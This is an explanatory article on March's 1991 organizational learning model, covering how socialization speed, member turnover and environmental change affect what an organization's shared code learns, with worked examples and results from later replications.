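# Member turnover and organizational learning: March's 1991 model and how fast AI safety should absorb newcomers

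## March's model of an organization that learns from its members

Organizational learning is a branch of management research that studies how organizations such as firms and universities gain knowledge and keep it as people come and go. One of its best-known models comes from James March, a professor at Stanford's business school. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), March simulated an organization of 50 people who learn from a shared body of beliefs, which he called the code. The code is in turn updated from the beliefs of the best-informed members. It stands for the beliefs held in an organization's rules, norms and procedures rather than in its members' heads. March found that when members learn the code quickly, replacing a moderate share of them with newcomers who have not learned it makes the code more accurate in the end, even though the newcomers know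 less on average than the people they replace.

March's paper became one of the most influential in its field. In *Revisiting James March (1991)*, Wilden, Hohberger and colleagues (2018) found 3,949 journal articles that cited March's paper between 1991 and 2016. Most of this work borrowed the terms "exploration" and "exploitation" from his title to explain innovation and firm performance, and only a few researchers extended his simulation.

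### Exploration and exploitation

March uses "exploration" to mean search, variation and experiment, and "exploitation" to mean refining and using what an organization already knows. An organization needs both. If it only explores, it runs many experiments but never gets good at anything. If it only exploits, it gets stuck with a practice that works tolerably well and never finds a better one. But the two compete for the same money and time. Managers sometimes choose between them openly, when they decide between investments. More often the choice is implicit in how the organization sets targets or rewards its staff.

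March worried that learning from experience tilts this choice towards exploitation, even where exploration would produce better results in the end. Organizations do more of what they can see has worked. The returns from exploitation are fairly certain, and they come soon and close to the people who did the work, so it is easy to see what produced them. The returns from exploration are uncertain and slow, and may well turn up in another part of the organization. March's example is basic research, which has less certain outcomes and longer time horizons than product development.

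The tilt then reinforces itself, because practice at an activity improves the organization's skill, which raises the reward for doing it and leads to more practice. An organization can become so competent at an inferior method that a superior one never looks worth trying, since its staff would do it badly at first. March called adaptive processes potentially self-destructive because steps that are each sensible on the evidence at hand can together leave the organization stuck with the inferior method.

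In the simulation, the same tension arises in how an organization and its members learn from each other. Teaching members the code spreads what the organization already knows, which is exploitation. But the organization can improve the code only by learning from members who disagree with it, so each successful lesson also reduces the disagreement that exploration needs.

### The rules

March wrote the program in the programming language BASIC, according to *The Lost Experiment in Exploration and Exploitation* (Kavanagh, 2011). The program represents reality as a list of 30 dimensions, each randomly set to 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each dimension can be thought of as a yes-or-no question about the organization's environment. In the basic version, the answers never change.

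Each of the 50 members holds a belief of 1, 0 or −1 on every dimension, where 0 means no opinion. These beliefs are random at the start, with the three values equally likely. The code can take the same values, but it starts at 0 on every dimension, so the organization begins with no official views.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Value in March's simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | Dimensions | Number of features of reality | 30 |
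| n | Members | Number of people in the organization | 50 |
| p1 | Socialization rate | Chance per period that a member gives up a belief that differs from the code and adopts the code's | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| p2 | Code learning rate | Sets how readily the code adopts the majority belief of the superior group | 0.5 in most runs |
| p3 | Turnover rate | Chance per period that a newcomer with random beliefs replaces a member | 0 in the basic version |
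| p4 | Turbulence | Chance per period that a dimension of reality flips | 0 in the basic version |

In each period, members learn from the code. If the code has a nonzero value on a dimension and a member's belief differs from it, the member switches to the code's value with probability p1. If the code's value is 0, meaning it has no position, the member's belief stays the same. Each dimension is a separate draw, so a member who disagrees with the code on ten dimensions will change an average of one of those beliefs per period if p1 is 0.1, and nine if p1 is 0.9.

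Meanwhile the code learns from members, though not from all of them. The program picks out the members whose beliefs match reality on more dimensions than the code's do. March called them the superior group. On each dimension the program finds the majority belief within this group. If the code already agrees with the majority, nothing changes. If it disagrees, it may switch, and a footnote in March's paper gives the odds. The code stays unchanged with probability

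(1 − p2)^k

where k is the number of people in the superior group who differ from the code on that dimension, minus the number who do not.

The formula works as if each of these k surplus dissenters made one attempt to change the code, and each attempt succeeded with probability p2. The code keeps its old value only if every attempt fails. With p2 at 0.5, a surplus of one changes the code 50% of the time, a surplus of two 75%, and a surplus of five about 97%.

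The chance that the code changes therefore depends not only on p2 but also on how large and how united the superior group is, and March noted that it probably depends on the size of the whole organization as well. Summaries of the model sometimes omit this. For instance, Jo (2024), in *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning*, restates the original rule with a fixed probability p2 and no exponent. March also did not say whether people with no opinion count towards the majority. Chanda, Ray and Mckelvey (2018) rebuilt the model from his description in *The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation* and did not count them.

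Nobody in the model observes reality. Members do not run experiments or see the results of acting on their beliefs, and they learn from one another only through the code. Reality affects learning only when the program compares total scores to decide who belongs to the superior group. Bray and Prietula (2007), in *Extending March's Exploration and Exploitation*, stress that these scores separate experts from everyone else but do not show which beliefs are true. Similarly, a company may know which of its sales managers get the best results without knowing why. If it copies what they do, it will copy their useless habits along with the good ones.

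This makes it a little surprising that the organization learns anything, since a member alone could not learn without a way to check a belief. In *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, Rodan (2005) writes that one of the most important lessons of March's paper, though seldom emphasized, is that members of a suitably arranged group can learn in conditions where each of them alone could not. This depends on the generous assumption that the ranking contains no errors, so that everyone in the superior group really does know more than the code.

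### One round by hand

For example, suppose reality has five dimensions, all with the value 1, and the organization has three members. The model has been running for a while, and the code already contains some beliefs.

| | Dim. 1 | Dim. 2 | Dim. 3 | Dim. 4 | Dim. 5 | Number correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Code | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Member A | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
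| Member B | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Member C | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

A and B each hold more correct beliefs than the code, which has two, so they form the superior group. C does not, so C's beliefs don't affect what the code learns this round.

On dimension 1, the code agrees with A and B, so it doesn't change. It doesn't change on dimensions 4 and 5 either, because A and B disagree with each other and there is no majority. It can change only on dimensions 2 and 3. On dimension 2, A and B both hold the true belief and the code holds the false one, so k is 2. With p2 at 0.5, the code keeps the false belief with probability 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, and adopts the true one with probability 75%.

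On dimension 3, A and B are both wrong, and the code contains no belief. k is again 2, so the code has a 75% chance of adopting their false belief. The rule works the same way in both cases because it doesn't depend on whether a belief is true. The most likely result of the round is that the code adopts both beliefs and becomes an exact copy of A, which has a probability of 9 in 16.

In the same period, the members learn from the code as it stood at the start. The code is 0 on dimension 3, so it teaches nothing there. A otherwise differs from the code only on dimension 2, where A is right, so A can only lose by learning. B may lose true beliefs on dimensions 2 and 5 and may gain one on dimension 4. C, who knows least, may gain two true beliefs and can't lose any. If p1 is 0.5, A and B will each end the period with half a correct belief fewer on average, and C with one more.

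The organization could thus lose the true belief on dimension 2. There is a 1 in 4 chance that the code fails to adopt it, and a 1 in 4 chance that A and B both abandon it. The probability that both happen is 1 in 16, and in that case no one in the organization still holds the true belief. It cannot come back, because members and the code only copy values that somebody already has. At a p1 of 0.9, the probability of this loss rises to about 1 in 5, which illustrates on a small scale why fast socialization lowers final knowledge in March's results.

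Dimension 3 is in a worse state because only C has the right answer. Once the code has adopted the false belief, C will adopt it too with probability p1 in each later period. The code could still learn the true belief if C learns enough from the code on other dimensions to outscore it and join the superior group. But C would have to do that before losing the true belief on dimension 3.

The same rules can also leave the organization with more correct beliefs than any member had at the start. Suppose B learns the truth about dimension 4 from the code and keeps the true beliefs on 2 and 5, which has a probability of 1 in 8 when p1 is 0.5. B now has four dimensions right. If the code has meanwhile picked up the truth on dimension 2, and later copies dimension 5 from B, it will also have four right, although nobody began with more than three. The code will then have combined knowledge that was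 scattered between A, B and itself, without anyone looking at reality.

### Two ways of scoring knowledge

March defines knowledge as the share of dimensions on which beliefs match reality. Code knowledge is this share for the code, and individual knowledge is the average share across members. In the example, the code starts at 0.4 and the three members average about 0.47.

Rodan, to whom March gave the original program, uses a different measure, which can be called net agreement. It multiplies each belief by the true value on that dimension, adds up the products and divides by the number of dimensions:

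net agreement = (1/m) × Σ (belief × reality)

A correct belief adds 1, a wrong one subtracts 1, and having no opinion adds nothing. The overall score runs from −1, when every belief is wrong, to 1, when every belief is correct. The random beliefs March gave the members score 0 on average. If the score were instead the share of beliefs that are correct, they would average one third by chance alone.

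The two measures also treat having no opinion differently. When the code in the example moves from no opinion to a false belief on dimension 3, its share correct does not change, because it was not right before either, but its net agreement drops by 0.2. If a code has an opinion on every dimension, its net agreement is twice its share correct, minus one, so a net agreement of 0.8 means the code is right on 90% of the dimensions.

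March's paper is inconsistent about which measure its graphs show. The text defines knowledge as the share correct. But March also says that members start with no knowledge on average, which is true only of net agreement. And in the runs where reality changes but membership does not, March reports that the code's knowledge eventually falls to 0, which he describes as accuracy no better than chance. A code that holds an opinion on everything and matches reality only by chance would have a share correct of 0.5 and a net agreement of 0. These passages and Rodan's choice of formula suggest that at least some of March's published figures show net agreement. Chanda and colleagues score by share correct, so their numbers and March's may not be directly comparable.

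The choice of measure can also change how the simulation runs, because it affects which members teach the code. In the first period the code is 0 on every dimension and scores 0 on either measure. If the measure is share correct, any member with at least one true belief outranks the code. Nearly every member has one, since the chance of getting none right out of 30 is about five in a million, and the majority view of such a large group is as likely to be false as true. If the measure is net agreement, only members with more right answers than wrong ones outrank the code. They make up a little under half of the organization, and their majority view is more likely to be true than false from the first period.

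## Why organizations that teach members quickly can learn less

When nobody leaves the organization and reality never changes, each step of learning in March's model makes members more like the code or the code more like the superior group. Members grow better informed on average but also more alike, until all 50 of them and the code hold the same belief on every dimension. Learning then stops permanently, because members have nothing left to copy from the code and no member outscores it. Some of the shared beliefs may be false, and no rule in the model can then correct them.

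At least one member almost certainly started out with any true belief that the organization lacks at the end. Each member begins with a one in three chance of holding the true belief on any given dimension, so about 17 of the 50 hold it. The chance that nobody does is less than two in a billion. An organization that settles on 24 true beliefs out of 30 has therefore lost six that some of its members once held.

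Rodan describes the process as an evolutionary one in which the code selects from a variety of beliefs. Without experiments or newcomers, the only variety is what the original members bring. Socialization uses up that variety, and if it does so too soon, the organization reaches a premature consensus. Rodan also argues that, without experiments, the organization can never know more than its best-informed member did at the start. This is not true under March's rules, because the code can combine true beliefs from different people. The best of 50 random members typically has about 16 of the 30 dimensions right, while the code in the simulations described below ends with between 21 and 25 on average.

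### The effect of the two learning speeds

March varied the socialization rate p1 and the code learning rate p2, and ran the simulation 80 times for each setting. Slower socialization led to greater knowledge at the end, though the organization took longer to get there. The advantage was largest when the code learned quickly, and organizations with a fast-learning code and slow-learning members ended up with by far the most knowledge.

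A member who copies the code usually gains straight away, because the code is consistently closer to reality than the average member. But only members who disagree with the code can improve it, and copying removes that disagreement. Suppose a new salesperson arrives with an unusual and better way of handling complaints, but drops it in the first week because the manual prescribes something else. The salesperson may well be better at the job overall for having read the manual, but the company has lost its chance to improve the manual. If the salesperson had taken a year to switch to the manual's method, somebody might have noticed the results of the better one.

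The direction of this effect is better supported than the exact levels in March's graphs. Chanda (2021) recounts in *Mandating Code Disclosure is Unnecessary* that Chanda and a co-author, Miller, tried to reproduce those graphs from the published description but failed. March then sent them the original program, which contained three features that the article left out or contradicted. When they removed these features, March's findings became stronger.

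Chanda and McKelvey's (2018) later reconstruction of the model, *A Computational Study Explaining Processes Underlying Phase Transition*, is a better source for exact figures. They ran the model 10,000 times per setting with p2 at 0.5 and scored knowledge as the share of dimensions correct. The code finished 80.0% correct with p1 at 0.2 and 69.8% correct with p1 at 0.8. Most of the drop occurs at the slow end of the range. Raising p1 from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the score by about three percentage points, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 lowers it by less than one.

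The best learning rate for the code depends on how fast members learn from it. March found that when socialization is slow, a faster-learning code ends up with more knowledge, but when socialization is fast, a slower-learning code does. He does not explain this reversal. A likely reason lies in the first period, when the code has no beliefs and the majority among random members is about as likely to be wrong as right. If the code learns from all members at this stage, March's rule implies that it adopts beliefs on about nine dimensions in ten when p2 is 0.9, but on only about a third when p2 is 0.1. Members keep their own beliefs wherever the code has none. A slow code therefore preserves more of the original variety until it is learning from better-informed members, and this matters most when members would otherwise copy its first beliefs immediately.

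### How early errors become permanent

Chanda and colleagues tracked the code's right and wrong beliefs over time in two organizations. In one, about seven-eighths of the members learned slowly (p1 of 0.1) and the rest learned quickly (p1 of 0.9). In the other, the proportions were reversed.

| | Mostly slow learners: right | Mostly slow learners: wrong | Mostly fast learners: right | Mostly fast learners: wrong |
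|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the code's first round of learning | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| After its second | 60% | 32% | 60% | 32% |
| After its fifth | 66% | 32% | 69% | 31% |
| At the end | 82% | 18% | 73% | 27% |

The two organizations are identical at first because members can't learn anything from the code until it has learned something itself. The code's first round of learning is little better than a series of coin tosses, but it leaves the code 40% right. After that, the code learns only from members who beat that score, so the second round is much better.

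After five rounds, the organization with mostly fast learners is slightly ahead, so a comparison at this point would suggest that quick socialization works. But many of the code's early errors remain, and the fast learners are now badly placed to remove them because they copied those errors, even on dimensions where they had originally been right. When they later join the superior group, they vote to keep these false beliefs. Slow learners are more likely to still hold the true belief when they get a chance to teach it. As a result, the organization with more slow learners cuts its errors from 32% to 18%, while the other only gets down to 27%.

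This also makes March's worry about exploitation more precise. The organization that teaches its members faster scores higher for a while, and those early scores are the only evidence available at the time. No one can tell from them that it will stop improving sooner.

### When slower learning does not help

March's simulations covered socialization rates from 0.1 to 0.9 and left out both ends of the range. Mitomi and Takahashi (2015), in *A Missing Piece of Mutual Learning Model of March (1991)*, simulated the missing rates and found that average knowledge peaks at an optimal socialization rate, because very slow learning by members causes frequent lock-ins. If members learned nothing from the code, it would soon be more accurate than every one of them and have no one left to learn from. Members need to add some of the code's true beliefs to their own to overtake it. In March's model, then,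 socialization can be too fast, but an organization does not learn best by teaching its members nothing.

The benefit of slow learning also depends on members' initial beliefs. Chanda and McKelvey replaced a random 15% of each member's beliefs with false ones, so that members started out 28% right and 43% wrong instead of a third each. This modest change reversed the result, and the code ended up 17% correct when most members learned slowly and 35% correct when most learned quickly.

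This happens because the code absorbed the majority's errors in its first round, which left it 84% wrong and 7% right. Members then learned these errors from the code. Its score was so low that even people who knew very little could outscore it, and the code learned from those who did. Under these conditions, a longer period of mutual learning mainly gives the code more time to destroy true beliefs, and Chanda and McKelvey conclude that the organization does better to keep that period short.

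It is unclear how far to rely on this reversal, because it may depend on Chanda and McKelvey's choice to score knowledge by the share of beliefs that are correct, which lets practically every member teach the code in the first round. Scoring by net agreement would admit fewer and better-informed teachers, which would keep much of the error out of the code. Still, slow learning preserves members' existing beliefs, which is useful only if enough of them are true and the organization can tell roughly who holds the true ones.

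### Fast learners gain from slow learners

So far the comparison has mostly been between organizations with different average speeds. March also asked whether it matters how a given average is made up, and compared organizations where everyone learned at the same rate with ones that combined fast learners (p1 of 0.9) and slow learners (p1 of 0.1). At every average rate tested, the mixed organization ended up knowing more. Chanda and McKelvey's figures for the code's final share correct show how much more:

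| Average p1 | Uniform organization | Mixed organization | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80.0% | 81.7% | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 77.1% | 80.9% | 3.8 |
| 0.4 | 74.8% | 79.7% | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 78.6% | 5.5 |
| 0.6 | 71.7% | 77.2% | 5.5 |
| 0.7 | 70.7% | 75.6% | 4.9 |
| 0.8 | 69.8% | 72.7% | 2.9 |

The gain is largest in the middle of the range, at more than five percentage points. A mixed organization with an average rate of 0.6 does as well as a uniform one with an average of 0.3. Even at an average of 0.8, where only about six of the 50 members are slow learners, they add three points.

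March varied the proportion of fast learners and looked at the organization after 20 periods, before it had settled. The slow learners contributed a disproportionate share of the improvement in the code because they still disagreed with it. But the fast learners were better informed, because they picked up each improvement almost as soon as it entered the code. Only the fast learners gained from having the other group around.

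Slow learners can at best catch up with fast learners, because everyone holds the same beliefs once the organization settles, and catching up can take a long time. In Chanda and McKelvey's runs, the average knowledge of the two groups came within one percentage point only after about 44 periods when most members were fast learners, and about 55 when most were slow.

Members therefore have an incentive to learn faster than is good for the organization. A member who switches from slow to fast learning soon becomes better informed, while the resulting loss comes later and is spread over the whole organization. March doubted that an organization would end up with the right proportion of slow learners if people could choose their own rates, since there is no obvious reason for an individual to learn slowly while others learn quickly. In economic terms, the slow learners' dissent is a public good,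 which people tend to undersupply because each contributor gives something up to provide it while everyone benefits.

The model may even understate the problem, because the only consequence of knowing less in the model is a lower score. In a real firm, someone who is slow to pick up the accepted way of doing things may be passed over for promotion or lose the job. But people also sometimes earn a reputation by being right when everyone else was wrong, and the model leaves out that reward too.

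### A race between the code and one dissenter

Simulations can show that fast socialization lowers final knowledge, but they make it hard to see how the speeds of socialization and of the code's learning combine. Jo reduced the model to a single belief, either right or wrong, and solved it exactly. In this version, p is the socialization rate and q is the code's learning rate, the chance per period that a wrong code adopts the truth as long as at least one member holds it.

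The simplest case that is not trivial starts with one member who is right, while the code and everyone else are wrong. In each period, one of three things happens:

- The code learns the truth from the dissenter, with probability q. The truth has then won, because the code will never give it up and everyone will eventually learn it. This is so even if the dissenter adopts the code's old belief in the same period.
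- The code fails to learn and the dissenter adopts its false belief, with probability p(1 − q). Nobody now holds the truth, and it is lost for good.
- Neither of them changes, with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The next period begins from exactly the same position.

Let x be the chance that the truth eventually wins. It can win at once, or it can survive the period and win later, in which case its chance is x again:

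x = q + (1 − p)(1 − q)x

Solving for x gives Jo's result:

x = q / (p + q − pq)

The number of members does not appear in the formula, since everyone but the dissenter already agrees with the code and has no effect on the outcome. The chances for some typical rates are as follows:

| | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| q = 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
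| q = 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

When q is 0.5, the truth prevails 91% of the time if the dissenter learns slowly from the code, but only 53% of the time if the dissenter learns quickly. An organization can offset fast socialization by learning quickly from its dissenters. If both learning rates are 0.9, the truth still prevails 91% of the time.

Jo points out that when the code is right, faster socialization spreads the truth sooner but doesn't change where the organization ends up, because everyone would have learned it anyway. If the code is wrong, faster socialization makes the truth more likely to disappear before it enters the code. So in the long run, faster socialization can only do harm. This conclusion leaves out the value of knowing something sooner, which may be considerable in practice.

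The same approach explains why a mix of learning speeds is better. Suppose two members are right instead of one, and q is 0.5. If both have a socialization rate of 0.5, the truth has a 76% chance of prevailing under Jo's equations. If one has a rate of 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average is the same but the chance rises to 91%. The organization loses the truth only if both members give it up, and the chance that both do so in the same period falls from 25% to 9%. Nearly all of the protection comes from the slow learner, since the chance would still be 91% if that member alone were right.

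Jo's version leaves out a difficulty central to March's model, which is that the code can learn errors from members who outscore it. A member may outscore the code by being right on 16 dimensions and pass on errors about the other 14. A lone dissenter who is right may also be outvoted by better-informed colleagues who happen to be wrong on that point. Jo's version has only one belief, so anyone who outscores the code must be right about it, and the code can never learn anything false. In the formula, a faster code is therefore always better, so it cannot reproduce March's finding that a slower code does better when socialization is fast.

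## When replacing members improves what the organization knows

Slow socialization improves the code because members hold on to their disagreements for longer. An organization can also bring in new disagreement by replacing members. March added this to the model with the turnover rate p3, the chance per period that a newcomer replaces a given member. Newcomers arrive with random beliefs, as the original members did, so on average they are right on a third of the dimensions. With 50 members and p3 at 0.1, about five people leave each period, and the average member stays about ten periods.

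March kept reality fixed and p2 at 0.5, and measured code knowledge after 20 periods. Moderate turnover raised code knowledge when socialization was fast (p1 of 0.9), but when socialization was slow (p1 of 0.1), code knowledge fell as turnover rose. Average individual knowledge fell in both cases, an effect March describes as strong, because with more turnover the average member has had less time to learn. But with fast socialization and moderate turnover, members who had been there for some time knew more than they would have without turnover, because they were learning from a better code.

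*Replicating agent-based models* (Chanda and Miller, 2019) identified disparities between March's article and the program, so the direction of these curves, as with his other graphs, is more reliable than their exact heights.

### Turnover does not slow socialization

Turnover changes how long members have been exposed to the code, and therefore how socialized they are on average. It does not change the socialization rate, p1, which is the same for everyone. In an organization with a p1 of 0.9, a newcomer will adopt nine-tenths of the code's positions in the first period, just as the original members would.

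A short calculation shows the size of this effect. Suppose the code has a fixed position on some dimension. A member who arrived disagreeing with it and has been through t rounds of learning still disagrees with probability (1 − p1)^t. Once turnover has been running for a while, the probability that a randomly chosen member has been through exactly t rounds is p3 × (1 − p3)^t. Multiplying the two and adding up over all values of t gives

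share of original disagreements still standing = p3 / (p1 + p3 − p1 × p3)

At a turnover rate of 0.1, this share is 11% in the fast organization (p1 = 0.9) and 53% in the slow one (p1 = 0.1). Without turnover, it eventually falls to zero in both. Turnover therefore maintains a little disagreement in the fast organization, but in the slow one it leaves members knowing less than half of what they could learn from the code.

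A company that loses a tenth of its staff each year and keeps its induction course as it is changes p3, while one that makes the course shorter or less insistent changes p1. Both changes leave more disagreement in the company, but only turnover also removes people who know things.

### What a newcomer has to offer

Newcomers can improve the organization's code even when they know less than the people they replace, because some of their true beliefs are missing from it. If an organization has settled on a code with 24 of the 30 dimensions right, every long-standing member has the same 24 right, so the code can learn nothing from them. A newcomer has an average of ten right, of which eight are also in the code and two are not. March describes old-timers' knowledge as largely redundant with the code, and novices' knowledge as less redundant and occasionally better.

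Those two extra truths are of no use to the organization at first, because the code learns only from people who outscore it. To do that, a newcomer would have to be right on at least 25 dimensions, with a one in three chance on each. The number of true beliefs follows a binomial distribution, so the probability is

Σ C(30, j) × (1/3)^j × (2/3)^(30 − j), added up for j from 25 to 30

which comes to about 2 in 100 million. At five newcomers per period, the organization would wait about eight million periods for one who could teach the code anything on arrival.

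Newcomers can therefore help only after the organization has taught them something. Suppose p1 is 0.5 and a newcomer goes through four rounds of learning while the code stays the same. Each disagreement between the newcomer and the code has a 1/2 chance of lasting through any one round, so it has a 1/16 chance of lasting through all four.

- On each of the 24 dimensions where the code is right, the newcomer began without the truth with probability 2/3. The probability of still lacking it is 2/3 × 1/16, or 1/24. These are the newcomer's remaining gaps.
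- On each of the six dimensions where the code is wrong, the newcomer began with the truth with probability 1/3. The probability of still having it is 1/3 × 1/16, or 1/48. These are the true deviations that have survived.

The newcomer outscores the code if they have more surviving deviations than gaps. The chance of having no gaps is (23/24)^24, or 36.0%, and the chance of having at least one surviving deviation is 1 − (47/48)^6, or 11.9%. The chance of both is 4.3%. A newcomer with one gap needs at least two surviving deviations, which adds another 0.2%. The remaining combinations add almost nothing, so the newcomer's total chance of outscoring the code is about 4.5%.

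The same calculation for other lengths of stay gives the following averages and probabilities:

| Rounds of learning | Correct where the code is right (of 24) | Correct where the code is wrong (of 6) | Chance of outscoring the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 0.000002% |
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 0.06% |
| 2 | 20 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 22 | 0.25 | 3.5% |
| 4 | 23 | 0.13 | 4.5% |
| 5 | 23.5 | 0.06 | 3.7% |
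| 6 | 23.75 | 0.03 | 2.4% |
| 8 | 23.9 | 0.01 | 0.7% |

Most newcomers never score higher than the code. Newcomers are most useful for a few periods after they have filled enough of the gaps in their knowledge. By the end of that time, they have usually given up whatever they knew that the code did not.

The few newcomers who outscore the code are very good teachers. About 95% of those who do so after four rounds have no gaps left in their beliefs, so they agree with the code wherever it is right and differ from it where it is wrong. If such a newcomer is alone in the superior group, the code can't lose a true belief by learning from them, and at a p2 of 0.5 it has an even chance of adopting the missing true belief in that period. If it doesn't, the newcomer may still hold that belief in the next period. Jo's formula for this race between the code and a single dissenter gives the truth a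 two in three chance of winning, provided the newcomer doesn't leave first.

These figures use the share of correct beliefs as the score. If the organization ranks people by net agreement instead, a newcomer's chance of outscoring the code rises to about 9 in a million before any learning and about 11% after four rounds, so newcomers still need to learn before they can teach the organization.

### Why turnover hurts the slow learners

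How long members stay useful to the code depends on p1, which explains why March found opposite effects for fast and slow socialization. At a p1 of 0.9, the chance of outscoring the code peaks at 4.0% after one round and falls to 0.2% by the third. The original members therefore stopped being useful almost immediately, and by period 20 only recent arrivals could still improve the code. Replacing a few old members doesn't harm the code, and it brings in people who might improve it within a period or two.

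At a p1 of 0.1, a newcomer needs about 26 periods to reach the same peak. With a turnover rate of 0.1, only about 6% of newcomers stay that long, and after the average stay of ten periods, the chance of outscoring the code is 0.4%. Turnover also removes original members who, by period 20, are close to the stage at which they have the most to teach. If the code had never changed, they would still hold about 12% of their initial disagreements with it at that point. Their replacements need about 26 more periods to become as useful. March's explanation is that slow learning combined with rapid turnover leads to too little exploitation.

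The calculation holds the code fixed, but in March's simulation the code changes. It begins with no beliefs and is much easier to outscore early on. For instance, a newcomer with four rounds of learning at a p1 of 0.5 has about a 9% chance of outscoring a code with only 20 dimensions right, double the chance against a code with 24. So the figures describe an organization that has already learned most of what its original members could teach it, and they are not predictions for period 20.

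### Rodan's longer runs

Rodan repeated the turnover experiment over 200 periods instead of 20, again averaging 80 runs per setting. The simulations covered turnover rates from 0.01% to 100% per period and socialization rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Rodan used net agreement to measure the average knowledge of individuals rather than the knowledge in the code.

In a stable world, knowledge peaked at a turnover rate of around 1%, which in an organization of 50 means one newcomer every two periods. At all three socialization rates, including the slowest, some turnover was better than none. The best turnover rate beat no turnover by an average of 8% in a stable world and 42% in a changing one. These figures are probably points on the net agreement scale rather than proportional gains, because Rodan's organizations without turnover scored about zero in the changing world, and a 42% increase on that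 would be negligible. If so, the gain in the stable world is about four percentage points in the share of correct beliefs, on top of a score that was already fairly high.

Turnover raised average individual knowledge here, whereas March found that it consistently lowered it. The formula above helps explain the increase. At a turnover rate of 1% and a p1 of 0.5, it implies that only about 2% of the disagreements newcomers bring remain at any moment. Newcomers' ignorance therefore hardly lowers the average, while any improvement they make to the code reaches everyone. At a turnover rate of 10%, 18% of the disagreements remain, and the loss of knowledge is much harder to make up.

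Rodan also found that turnover reverses the ranking of socialization rates. In a stable world, slow socialization did best when turnover was below about 0.3% per period, which matches March's results for an organization with fixed membership. Above 3%, fast socialization did best. In the changing world, the thresholds were 0.1% and 10%. The best turnover rate was about ten times as high with fast socialization as with slow. When newcomers keep bringing in variety, the organization mainly needs to teach them before they leave.

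Part of this reversal comes from Rodan's choice of measure. Newcomers' untaught beliefs have an average net agreement of zero, so the average member's score equals the code's score times the share of members' beliefs that socialization has already had a chance to correct. At a turnover rate of 0.1, that share is 89% if p1 is 0.9 and 47% if p1 is 0.1. An organization with fast socialization would therefore score much higher on average individual knowledge even if its code were no better. The reversal is good evidence that high turnover calls for quick training if the aim is well-informed members, but weaker evidence that quick training then produces a better code.

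To check that the results did not depend on a few chosen settings, Rodan then ran many simulations with random parameter values and statistically estimated how each parameter affected the outcome. Turnover directly lowered average individual knowledge but increased the variety of members' beliefs, and more variety was associated with a better-informed superior group. March described the same two opposing effects.

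### Does the longer run explain the difference?

With slow socialization, March found that turnover only lowered knowledge, whereas Rodan found that a little turnover helped. They measured different things, tried different turnover rates and ran the model for different lengths of time. The difference in measures can't explain the disagreement, because Rodan's average includes newcomers who have learned nothing yet, which should make turnover look worse than it does under March's measure.

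Time is a more plausible explanation, because low turnover rarely brings in useful newcomers. In the settled organization with 24 dimensions right and a p1 of 0.5, a turnover rate of 1% adds an average of about 0.09 newcomers to the superior group per period. This adds up to fewer than two chances to improve the code over 20 periods, but about 17 over 200.

Jo's version of the model allows a cleaner test because it has a single belief that is either right or wrong. Jo added turnover for the simplest case, an organization with one member. The member starts right and the code starts wrong. In each step, the organization replaces the member with probability u, and the replacement is right half of the time.

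After two steps, the effect of turnover depends on the two learning rates:

- With a socialization rate p of 0.4 and a code learning rate q of 0.6, any amount of turnover does harm, however small. The member is right 60% of the time without turnover and 50% of the time with complete turnover.
- With p at 0.7 and q still at 0.6, the figure rises from 51% without turnover to a peak of 52% when u is about 0.4.
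- If the code learns very slowly and the member very quickly, complete turnover is best. With p at 0.9 and q at 0.1, it raises the figure from 10% to 50%. But 50% is no better than guessing, and turnover wins here only because the member would otherwise have learned a falsehood from the code.

In the long run, the learning rate of the code drops out, and the chance that the member is right becomes

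(p + (½ − p) × u) / (p + (1 − p) × u)

As u gets closer to zero, this chance approaches 100%. An organization without turnover can lose the truth forever, but even slight turnover will eventually bring in people who hold it, and the code will eventually learn it and retain it permanently. So a little turnover always beats none if the organization waits long enough.

Turnover can take a long time to help. If we work through Jo's equations step by step with p at 0.4 and q at 0.6, a very small amount of turnover lowers the member's chance of being right up to the fourteenth step and raises it from the fifteenth onwards. The code benefits from the third step. The steps of a one-member organization don't correspond to periods in March's model, but the example shows that the same turnover rate can be harmful at one time and helpful later.

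The long-run chance that the member is right also depends on the turnover rate, as the table shows. The no-turnover column uses Jo's earlier formula for a single dissenter, with q = 0.5.

| | No turnover | u = 0.01 | u = 0.1 | u = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | 91% | 95% | 74% | 55% |
| p = 0.5 | 67% | 99% | 91% | 67% |
| p = 0.9 | 53% | 99% | 95% | 74% |

When socialization is slow, an organization ends up knowing more with 1% turnover than with none, but 10% turnover reduces what it knows even in the long run. The scale on March's graph is marked in steps of 0.1, so March may never have tried a rate near Rodan's best one. A longer run of his simulation at 10% turnover might still have shown a loss of knowledge with slow learners.

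The difference between March and Rodan therefore probably comes from both the longer run and the lower rates. Jo's table also reproduces Rodan's reversal, since slow socialization does best without turnover and fast socialization does best at turnover rates of 10% and above. But it exaggerates the benefit of very low turnover, because Jo's code, unlike March's, can never learn anything false.

### When reality changes

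In the simulations so far, reality stayed fixed, so newcomers could only correct errors the organization had already made. March also ran simulations with turbulence, in which each dimension of reality flips with probability p4 per period. These flips create new errors even if the organization had everything right.

Suppose an organization's beliefs have frozen because everyone agrees. When a dimension flips, a true belief about it becomes false and a false one becomes true. The expected agreement on each dimension is therefore multiplied by (1 − p4) − p4 in every period, so that after t periods

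net agreement = starting net agreement × (1 − 2 × p4)^t

March set p4 at 0.02, so a little more than one dimension flips every two periods. Net agreement then shrinks by 4% per period and halves in about 17 periods. An organization whose beliefs froze when 90% were correct would have about 70% correct 17 periods later and about 51% after 100 periods, which is close to chance.

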